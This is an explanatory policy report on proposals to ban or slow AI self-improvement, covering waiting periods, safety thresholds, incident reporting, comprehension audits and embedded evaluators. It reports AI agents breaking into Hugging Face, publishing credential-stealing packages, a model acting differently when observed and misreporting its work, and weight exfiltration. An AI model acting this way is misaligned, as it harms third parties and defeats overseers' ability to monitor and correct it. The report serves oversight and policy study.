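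Twenty-five people are too few to represent the field, and the remark is one person's opinion, but it describes the four definitions well. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the most concrete, and it would ban a large model that people built themselves while allowing a small one that an AI built alone. "Loss of human control over AI development" describes the danger much better, but no inspector could measure it.

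A law against dangerous self-improvement could start with a broad standard and let a specialist agency fill in the details. Khanna proposes roughly this, as do Sanders and Casar. Other laws also use imprecise standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, and companies must not unreasonably restrain trade. Legislatures didn't define either phrase exhaustively, and courts and agencies have worked out what each requires case by case.

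This is a fair answer to the claim that a ban needs a perfect definition, but courts learned what reasonable care means from thousands of accidents. If the supporters of a ban are right about the stakes, there may not be a second case of runaway self-improvement to learn from, so the agency would have to settle the details in advance, using near misses and laboratory experiments.

American courts also tolerate less vagueness in criminal law, and strike down statutes if ordinary people can't tell what they forbid. Both proposals carry criminal penalties, so it would make sense to use the broad standard for the agency's power to order a stop, and to allow prosecution only for breaches of a short, exact list.

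Such a list might begin like this: "A developer of a frontier model must not let an AI system change the training method, the evaluator, the monitoring or the shutdown controls of that model or its successor, unless a named person who can explain the change has approved it." The engineer with the coding agent would comply by reading the code. The tuning program would comply because it only picks settings within an approved method. An agent could still rewrite its scaffold, but not delete its logs. The model training its successor unaided would break the rule the first time it changed the training method.

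This wording also has weaknesses. It forbids only certain changes to an agent's scaffold, so the agent could still become much more capable through other changes there. It needs a definition of "frontier model", which again means setting a threshold that becomes less effective over time. An agent could also greatly improve the next model by finding better training data, without changing the training method or needing approval. A drafter could add training data to the list, but AI systems now prepare so much of it that people would constantly have to approve changes.

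### The case for and against a ban

Supporters mainly cite the size of the danger. Introducing his bill, Sanders said that "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal" when racing towards a cliff. He also argues that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders continue if they admit they are losing control. Khanna distinguishes the risk of losing control from the risk that people will misuse powerful AI, and thinks both are serious enough to justify stopping self-improvement until there are safeguards. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) calls for limits on recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. He speaks for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and cites the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, in support.

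They also argue that it is unfair to regulate AI less than other industries. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" and said that no other industry sets its own limits based on its tolerance for risk.

Some people inside the companies agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support shows that some people who know the technology share the fear, but a handful of signatories is too few to show how common it is among their colleagues.

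The main argument against a ban is competition with China. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that China would overtake the United States if the federal government and the states imposed regulations. According to The Standard, the administration's Executive Order 14409 also rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models. Both ban proposals rely on that kind of licensing or approval.

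Khanna replies that the Chinese government doesn't want to lose control of AI either, and that a closed society has even more to fear from it. He wants a treaty that bans recursive self-improvement and allows monitoring of the leading laboratories. The American and Chinese governments plausibly share this interest, but they would still have to agree on a definition, which the sponsors of the American proposals haven't done among themselves. The Sanders-Casar Act would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, but its domestic pause would begin without one. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, object to this.

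Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports another objection from Johnson, who considers Congress less qualified than the companies to understand the technology and hopes that any safeguards will be voluntary. Trump similarly expects the companies to police one another because they have so much to lose. Limited expertise is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a poor reason to have no statute, because Congress regularly leaves such details to expert agencies. As for voluntary safeguards, the companies already had strong reasons to contain their agents in 2026, and the agents broke into other organisations' systems anyway.

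Some critics share the supporters' fears but don't support a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse their ban. Amodei would rather slow self-improvement than forbid it. Ball's objection that developers have long used AI to improve AI applies most strongly to a broad process definition and to the precursor clause. It is much weaker against a ban that names a few decisions people must make.

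The November elections improved the prospects of such bills, but they are still not good. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the Sanders-Casar Act, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

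The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects passage to be difficult, partly because Trump opposes anything that could hold the industry back. If he vetoed a ban, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

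## Slowing self-improvement: waiting periods and safety conditions

A speed limit would leave most kinds of self-improvement legal but require developers to wait, or show that their safeguards work, before taking the next step. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law with both requirements. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely.

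### Amodei's proposal

Amodei has called for laws that would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to keep the self-improvement loop from running away and to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

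Regulators could also stop a company from training or deploying a model above a set capability threshold if its safeguards had not improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and would let an agency set the thresholds, but Diario TI notes that he gives no values for them.

The law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, so their duties would begin well before release.

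### Anthropic's 14-day trial

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule exempts alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls it an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This postpones the model's creation, whereas the 14-day rule postpones a model's use in research. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work wasn't going well enough by January. He also said the delay had helped the company move staff to security and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal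 systems.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and the company alone decides when it is ready to start. Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. That makes the delay more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also means Anthropic had already disclosed it before the essay.

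The 14-day period is harder to verify. According to Tech Trenches, the essay suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but does not mention anyone logging which jobs used the new model.

A company that waits voluntarily also puts itself at a disadvantage. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers. She adds that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. A law would remove that reason to relax requirements, at least among the companies it covers.

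### How much a wait slows the loop

If each generation of models must be built by the one before, a 60-day wait allows at most 6 generations a year (365/60), a 90-day wait at most 4, and Anthropic's 14-day wait at most 26. These maximums assume that building a model takes no time. The table shows the number of generations a year when building time is added to the wait.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
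|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If each generation takes 120 days to build, a 60-day wait reduces the number of generations per year by a third. If AI reduces the building time to 10 days, the same wait reduces the number by about 86%. The comparison with a control rod is fair because the wait has the most effect when the loop is fastest. With a 10-day building time, Anthropic's 14-day wait would still allow 15 generations a year, far too many for people to study each one properly.

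### What the limit leaves open

During a waiting period, a developer can still build its next model with models that have completed their wait, so it loses only the extra help from the newest one. If the newest model would make research 1.5 times as fast, work that takes 60 days with the older model would take 40 with the newest. A 60-day wait would then delay the developer by 20 days, and a 14-day wait by less than five. If the newest model would make research three times as fast, the 60-day wait would delay the developer by 40 days.

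**Each generation can improve by more.** Six generations that each improve by 20% multiply capability by about 3, and so do four that each improve by about 31%. Longer gaps make these larger jumps easier, because researchers can combine several improvements in the next training run. In Burtsev's model, too, a wait slows self-amplifying progress but doesn't end it.

If a waiting period applied only to newly trained models, an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine could keep rewriting its scaffold around a model that had already completed its wait.

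**Safety work can also improve capability.** Suppose a new model searches the company's training tasks for any that a model can pass by cheating, and repairs them. This is useful safety work, but the next model will also learn more from the repaired tasks. Dropping the exemption for safety work would be worse, because the new model then couldn't help find dangerous faults, including its own. The law could allow the work during the waiting period but keep its results out of frontier training until the period ends.

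### What a statute has to define

Tech Trenches notes that Amodei names no bill text or sponsor for the speed limit, so a drafter would have to write the definitions. The simplest definitions are easy to get around.

| Term | Simple definition | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | One trained from scratch | Retrain an old model heavily |
| Advances the frontier | Much better than the developer's previous model | Improve in many steps, each too small to count |
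| End of training | The day the developer announces it | Use an unfinished version for research, or announce early and keep training |
| Improving capability | Writing the next model's training program | Have the new model produce training data or grade answers instead |
| Power to extend | An agency may extend the wait | Delay the agency's tests until the time runs out |

The frontier is hard to define because companies keep their best models secret. A developer that doesn't know what its rivals have in-house can't tell whether its own model is ahead of theirs. An agency that tested every frontier model could make the comparison without revealing the scores.

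The power to extend matters because a fixed wait ends whether or not anyone has learned anything about the model. Under the 2025 Senate bill, Congress would have to approve any new definition from the energy secretary by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If an extension needed the same approval, the 60 days would almost certainly run out first.

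### A sample clause and three tests

A short clause might read as follows:

> 1. A frontier developer must register the final weights of every frontier model it trains or obtains. The agency must test each one for skill at AI research.
> 2. A model is new if its test score exceeds, by more than the published margin, the score of every model that has completed a wait.
> 3. Nobody may use a frontier model for capability work until it is registered or, if it is new, until 60 days after registration.
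> 4. Capability work means designing, training or grading a frontier model, producing training data for one, or improving the software that does any of these.
> 5. Safety work registered in advance is exempt, but nobody may use its results in frontier training until the wait ends.
> 6. The agency may extend the wait once, by up to 60 days, in a published decision with reasons.

A developer registers a large new model, its best so far, on 1 March, and the model beats all the others in the agency's tests. The model can start capability work on 30 April. Until then, it can look for holes in the company's security and, if release is otherwise legal, serve customers. Some customers build frontier models themselves, and the word "nobody" in the rule covers them too, but the seller would struggle to notice a rival's engineer using the model to write training code. It would be safer to keep the model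 from other frontier developers until the wait ends.

If a developer fine-tunes an older model on the developer's own research code and the new version exceeds the margin, that version has to wait, even if the fine-tuning took very little computing power. But the clause handles repairs badly. Suppose the developer finds on day 50 that its new model hides its mistakes, and retrains it to stop. The repaired version has different weights and still beats every model that has completed a wait, so its 60 days start again, which gives the developer a reason to leave the fault alone. An amendment could count the days already waited toward the repaired version's 60, unless that version beats the one originally registered by more than the margin.

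A company that licenses a rival's model can use it for research as soon as the company registers it, provided the model has already completed its waiting period. If the company downloads a stronger model that its foreign developer never registered, the company must register the model and wait 60 days, although developers in other countries can use it immediately. Training on the foreign model's answers wouldn't avoid the wait, because the clause covers the production of training data.

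The clause also lets a company skip the wait if its model only catches up with one that has completed its wait. This helps challengers, but the challenger's model may have faults that nobody has studied. A legislature more worried about safety than competition could make every frontier model wait.

### Making progress depend on safeguards

A safety condition lasts until the developer meets it, however long that takes, but it needs reliable measures of both capability and safety.

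OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The measure they favour, alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has N pieces and the model gave each one, before seeing it, the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

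perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave two pieces the probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely pieces each time.

A developer can calculate a model's perplexity, a single number, before releasing it. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would also miss gains from a better scaffold. A law that relied on it alone would therefore underestimate the capabilities of the systems most useful for AI research.

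OpenAI wants the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can reliably follow what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start. Rodriguez reports that safety testers found GPT-6 Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading. An inspector could measure both behaviours. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

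The legal result in such a case depends on who has to prove what. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. If the law requires one, a developer who can't tell whether the activity is safe enough has to stop. Under the proposed Frontier Act, the government could suspend or restrict development if a company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Uncertainty about safety would probably not meet that standard.

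According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI set out in September how to make a safety case for training new models and said it was trying to put this into practice. He doubts this would be enough but thinks a full version would be far better than current practice. OpenAI had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. The company still hoped to keep training the same base model, which a safety condition on release alone would allow.

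OpenAI's essay relies on standards shared between laboratories. Diario TI notes that the essay gives governments no specific role, sets no first limit, and does not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Amodei wants the conditions written into law. The two proposals could still be combined if a legislature required developers to meet thresholds that the laboratories had helped design.

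Thresholds can also depend on forecasts. According to *A machine without a Sabbath*, an opinion piece in The Times of Israel, Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met the AI research threshold in its own safety policy. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on any model then in use. A statute could use a similar trigger to make conditions apply before a dangerous model exists, though companies would have an incentive to forecast slow progress.

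### Is a speed limit too weak?

Casar responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his call to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Khanna had complained that Amodei's September essay didn't go "nearly far enough" because it didn't call for a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the waiting periods too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

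Yoon is largely right about the wait on its own. A delay of about 20 days per generation wouldn't undo the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic. The wait is better suited to preventing a much faster loop from starting. The threshold conditions could slow the present pace more, but how much depends on values that nobody has set.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, object to the safety conditions themselves. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to judge a model's future dangers, so reviewing models one at a time could let dangerous work continue with official approval. Placing the burden of proof on the developer helps only if the assessors can recognise a bad argument. A fixed waiting period avoids this problem because nobody has to judge whether a model is safe.

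thezvi supports Amodei's call for audited risk reports but worries that a company could satisfy the rules on paper. He accuses Anthropic of having already written one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping a separate policy for its real decisions. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build powerful AI safely, or that it would notice and stop if it couldn't.

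None of these objections is a reason to reject a waiting period as a minimum requirement. A waiting period is compatible with a ban on unreviewed self-improvement, and inspectors can check a date much more easily than they can judge whether a system has become superintelligent.

Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slower progress could delay new cures and other large benefits. They want the government to prepare now so that it has the option of slowing down later, through measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. A legislature could follow this advice by enacting the waiting period but applying it only once developers can build a new generation in, say, less than 60 days. Developers would not have to wait while self-improvement is slower, but regulators would need reliable reports of how long each generation takes to build.

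### Would it favour the companies already ahead?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded that the company's leaders were sincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also believes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, means what he writes, but argues that every proposal in Amodei's September essay benefits Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks that regulating laboratories with "armies of lawyers" lets them write the rules.

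The wait is a poor example of this because it hurts the leading company most, giving its rivals time to catch up. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes even a six-week delay substantial. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The charge is stronger against the testing, audits and outside evaluators that Amodei also wants. These cost roughly the same for a rich company as for a challenger that has just reached the frontier, and Tech Trenches points out that the challenger has much less money. A legislature could reduce the rich company's advantage by funding the tests through a levy on frontier developers' revenue.

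Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of a conflict of interest than Amodei's essay. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to bring the case to a federal judge, and no other federal agency could have ordered a company to stop. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who likes much of the essay, wrote that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had backed. He suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and then asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly.

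Le Pogam also objects that Amodei would give officials great power without explaining how to keep them in check. This is a good argument for making the agency publicly justify every extension and for limiting how long each one can last. The agency could then delay a company's research, but it couldn't quietly stop it altogether.

### Would it help China?

Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the wait delayed American developers by 20 days per generation and they built three generations a year, they would lose about 60 days a year. That would use up a six-month lead in about three years, assuming Chinese developers kept their present pace and didn't wait themselves.

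Amodei's answer is to slow China as well. In September, he backed restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against copying frontier models by training on their answers without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His November essay adds limits on China's remote access to data centres, and thezvi lists three bills on chip controls that the essay supports. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, so he worries less about losing it.

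Protection against theft may matter more to the American lead than the length of the wait. A Chinese developer that stole the weights of the newest American model could erase most of that lead at once, while a 60-day wait would reduce it gradually. Anthropic's delay was partly meant to prevent such a theft, so part of the delay may have protected its lead.

Export controls are more likely to preserve the lead than to persuade China to accept a similar limit. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Trump also rejected a slowdown. The wait would be much easier to defend if both countries adopted it, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

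## Finding out whether a limit has been broken

Suppose a law makes developers wait 60 days before using a new model for research, and on day 30 an engineer asks the new model to fix a bug in its successor's training code. The breach takes a few minutes, happens inside the company, and leaves an ordinary-looking change to a file. Hugging Face noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into it, but in this case nobody outside the company has lost anything, so nobody has a reason to call a regulator.

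An inspector has to find out which model did a piece of work, who decided to use the result and whether anyone checked it. Signs of AI involvement aren't enough, because they are nearly everywhere. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development. The facts an inspector needs are also getting harder to establish. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said Anthropic had reached a stage at which software does the reviewing and people step in only for exceptions. He said the company was pushing towards the next stage, in which Claude starts most of the agents.

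### Incident reports

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty hinges on one definition. Legislators wrote the definition of "serious incident" for AI systems with a particular use, and didn't adapt it when they added the rules for models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

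- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face attack could plausibly count only as harm to property, but "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects. If so, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

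The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance both get around this by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. One example in the guidelines is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so the model can apparently be the attacker as well as the target. Neither document binds a court. The code also lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must deal with, but it's unclear whether they have to report a loss of control that doesn't involve a breach.

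The Act also might not require anyone to report an attack by unreleased models alone, because it mainly covers models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The duty to report is easier to establish in that case because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the attack was under way, also took part.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. The Institute for Law and AI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI didn't report the May incident.

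SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has four categories of reportable incident. Three of them require physical harm to have happened, so the theft of a frontier model's weights isn't reportable unless somebody is hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can always dispute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days, but a shorter deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident.

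None of these definitions clearly covers a model that designs and trains its successor without human review and harms nobody. The institute recommends that California list events an outsider could observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and require companies to report them whether or not harm follows. It also recommends making near misses reportable and requiring companies to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that they can't avoid reporting by not looking. These changes would be a considerable improvement, but they would catch unreviewed self-improvement only at companies that already have a control against it. A statute that requires human approval should therefore make every missed approval reportable.

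Companies also need a reason to report incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that developers have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. The institute suggests copying aviation, where people who report an incident get some protection from sanctions.

### Companies' own risk reports

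Regular reports can cover risks that have not yet caused an incident. Under SB 53, large frontier developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the duty applies to models that the public can't yet use. But developers have to summarise only the assessments they chose to make, so one that examines its internal use less thoroughly has less to report. The institute would require quarterly reports on a fixed list of risks, including those from automated AI research.

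Even a detailed report may prove little. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it found that the company's conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support. The report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and framing of its questions, and the difficulty people generally have in judging such things accurately. If a regulator used a survey like this to prove a breach, the company's lawyers could raise the same objections.

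Reports also go out of date quickly. METR's review came out in May, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* limits its conclusions to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, excluding Claude Mythos Preview.

### Logs and computing records

Computing records are the hardest evidence to fake, because large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A company that declared a much smaller run would have to account for the remaining chip time.

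But the same records don't show whether a person or a model designed the run, and they miss changes to a scaffold.

Code repositories keep a record of each change, and some AI tools label their work. Bodkin and colleagues searched for such labels in 2,135 open-source repositories, mostly belonging to AI developers. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of proposed changes had traces of AI. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no label and a common way of combining changes erases labels. A statute could require developers to record which model wrote each change, which person approved it, and when.

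AI agents may be able to interfere with the records used to monitor them. METR, a nonprofit, argued in an October entry listed on its *Updates* page that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. Bodkin and colleagues describe a way to test monitoring, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues call oversight red-teaming. The company secretly instructs an AI to sabotage an experiment, then checks whether its monitoring detects the sabotage. An inspector could ask for the results before relying on the logs.

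### Audits, and whether anyone understands the work

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require annual audits from 2028. Auditors can compare a company's records with its rules and ask about the gaps. But a yearly audit may come too late, because a company can finish training several models between audits. Anthropic finished three between July and October 2026.

A conventional audit can also confirm that someone approved every change but not that they understood what they approved. The comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, tests that understanding. The auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new training method or a finished experiment, and study its code and history before telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice and ask the people responsible what the work does, why they designed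 it that way, how it can fail and how they reached their results. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer.

To pass, the team needs someone who can adequately answer each question about the design, the code and the process, though it needn't be the same person each time, and someone who is reasonably familiar with the findings. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can. If the gaps are in less important areas, the team passes conditionally, with a deadline for filling them. If the team fails, the company must stop releasing or internally using any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

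An invented case in the paper shows why the auditors ask follow-up questions. A team has built software that tests many training set-ups and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says the software excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the software instead gives those runs the median score of the completed runs. A run that crashed could win, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every code change.

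If a share p of a company's work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. At 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. This is enough to reveal a general loss of understanding, but not to catch a single breach. If one change in 1,000 is illegal, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it, so auditors would also need to choose some cases on suspicion.

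No frontier developer has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, plus onboarding. So far, they have measured how closely people review open-source code. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with traces of AI and by 54% for changes without them, though some of the latter probably involved AI too. Fewer comments suggest less attention, but they don't show that anyone has stopped understanding the code.

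### Embedded evaluators so far

An evaluator embedded in a company for months should see much more than a visiting auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September to give such evaluators access like an employee's.

The early arrangements at OpenAI fell well short of that. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days there, later extended to six. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's.

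In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, staff accompanied both researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could redact the broad summary released to the public. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed.

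On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
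| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of the terms are reasonable. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors have no access to Slack, where employees talk to each other, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If a law required human approval for changes to a training method, these assessors might not look for breaches of it.

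Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was weaker than its later one. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company.

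Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and may ask METR to redact only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data. METR can publicly explain what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the redaction. These terms are much closer to the promise, but Anthropic can also request redactions about model architecture, which could include the details that explain why research has sped up.

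Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks, but those inspectors work for the regulator, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. To use embedded evaluators as a source of evidence, a legislature would have to guarantee their access, let them choose what to examine, and require them to report breaches to the authorities.

### Whistleblowers

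Employees know about decisions that no log records. thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. In the week he left, Balesni heard auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked his colleagues why, since Altman had already promised auditors employee-like access. "Nobody had a good answer," he wrote. An auditor who read only the final agreement would not have learned this.

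Fair or not, the firings will also make colleagues more hesitant to talk to evaluators, because OpenAI's stated reason involved improper sharing of information during work with outside safety researchers. SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation if they report serious dangers. But the engineers who train the models are the people most likely to witness a breach of a waiting period, so a law on self-improvement should protect them too. It should also override any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from contacting the regulator.

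Automation may eventually weaken this source too, because employees can't report a change that no human has read. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more.

### Can anyone prove that a program is safe?

Even an inspector with every file might be unable to tell what a program will do. Computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve at all, rules out a general test that correctly sorts every possible program into safe and unsafe. The proof takes four steps:

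1. Suppose someone has written such a test. It reads any program and always answers correctly whether the program will ever do some forbidden thing, such as deleting its logs.
2. Take any program T that doesn't touch the logs, and write a new program: "Run T. When T finishes, delete the logs."
3. The new program deletes the logs if T finishes, and never does so if T runs for ever. The test's answer therefore also reveals whether T finishes.
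4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that asks the method about itself and then does the opposite of the answer. So the safety test can't exist either.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To decide whether the new program is safe, the test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove for more than 250 years.

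Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues replaced "delete the logs" with "harm humans". They concluded that no algorithm could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine, and that no general test could identify one.

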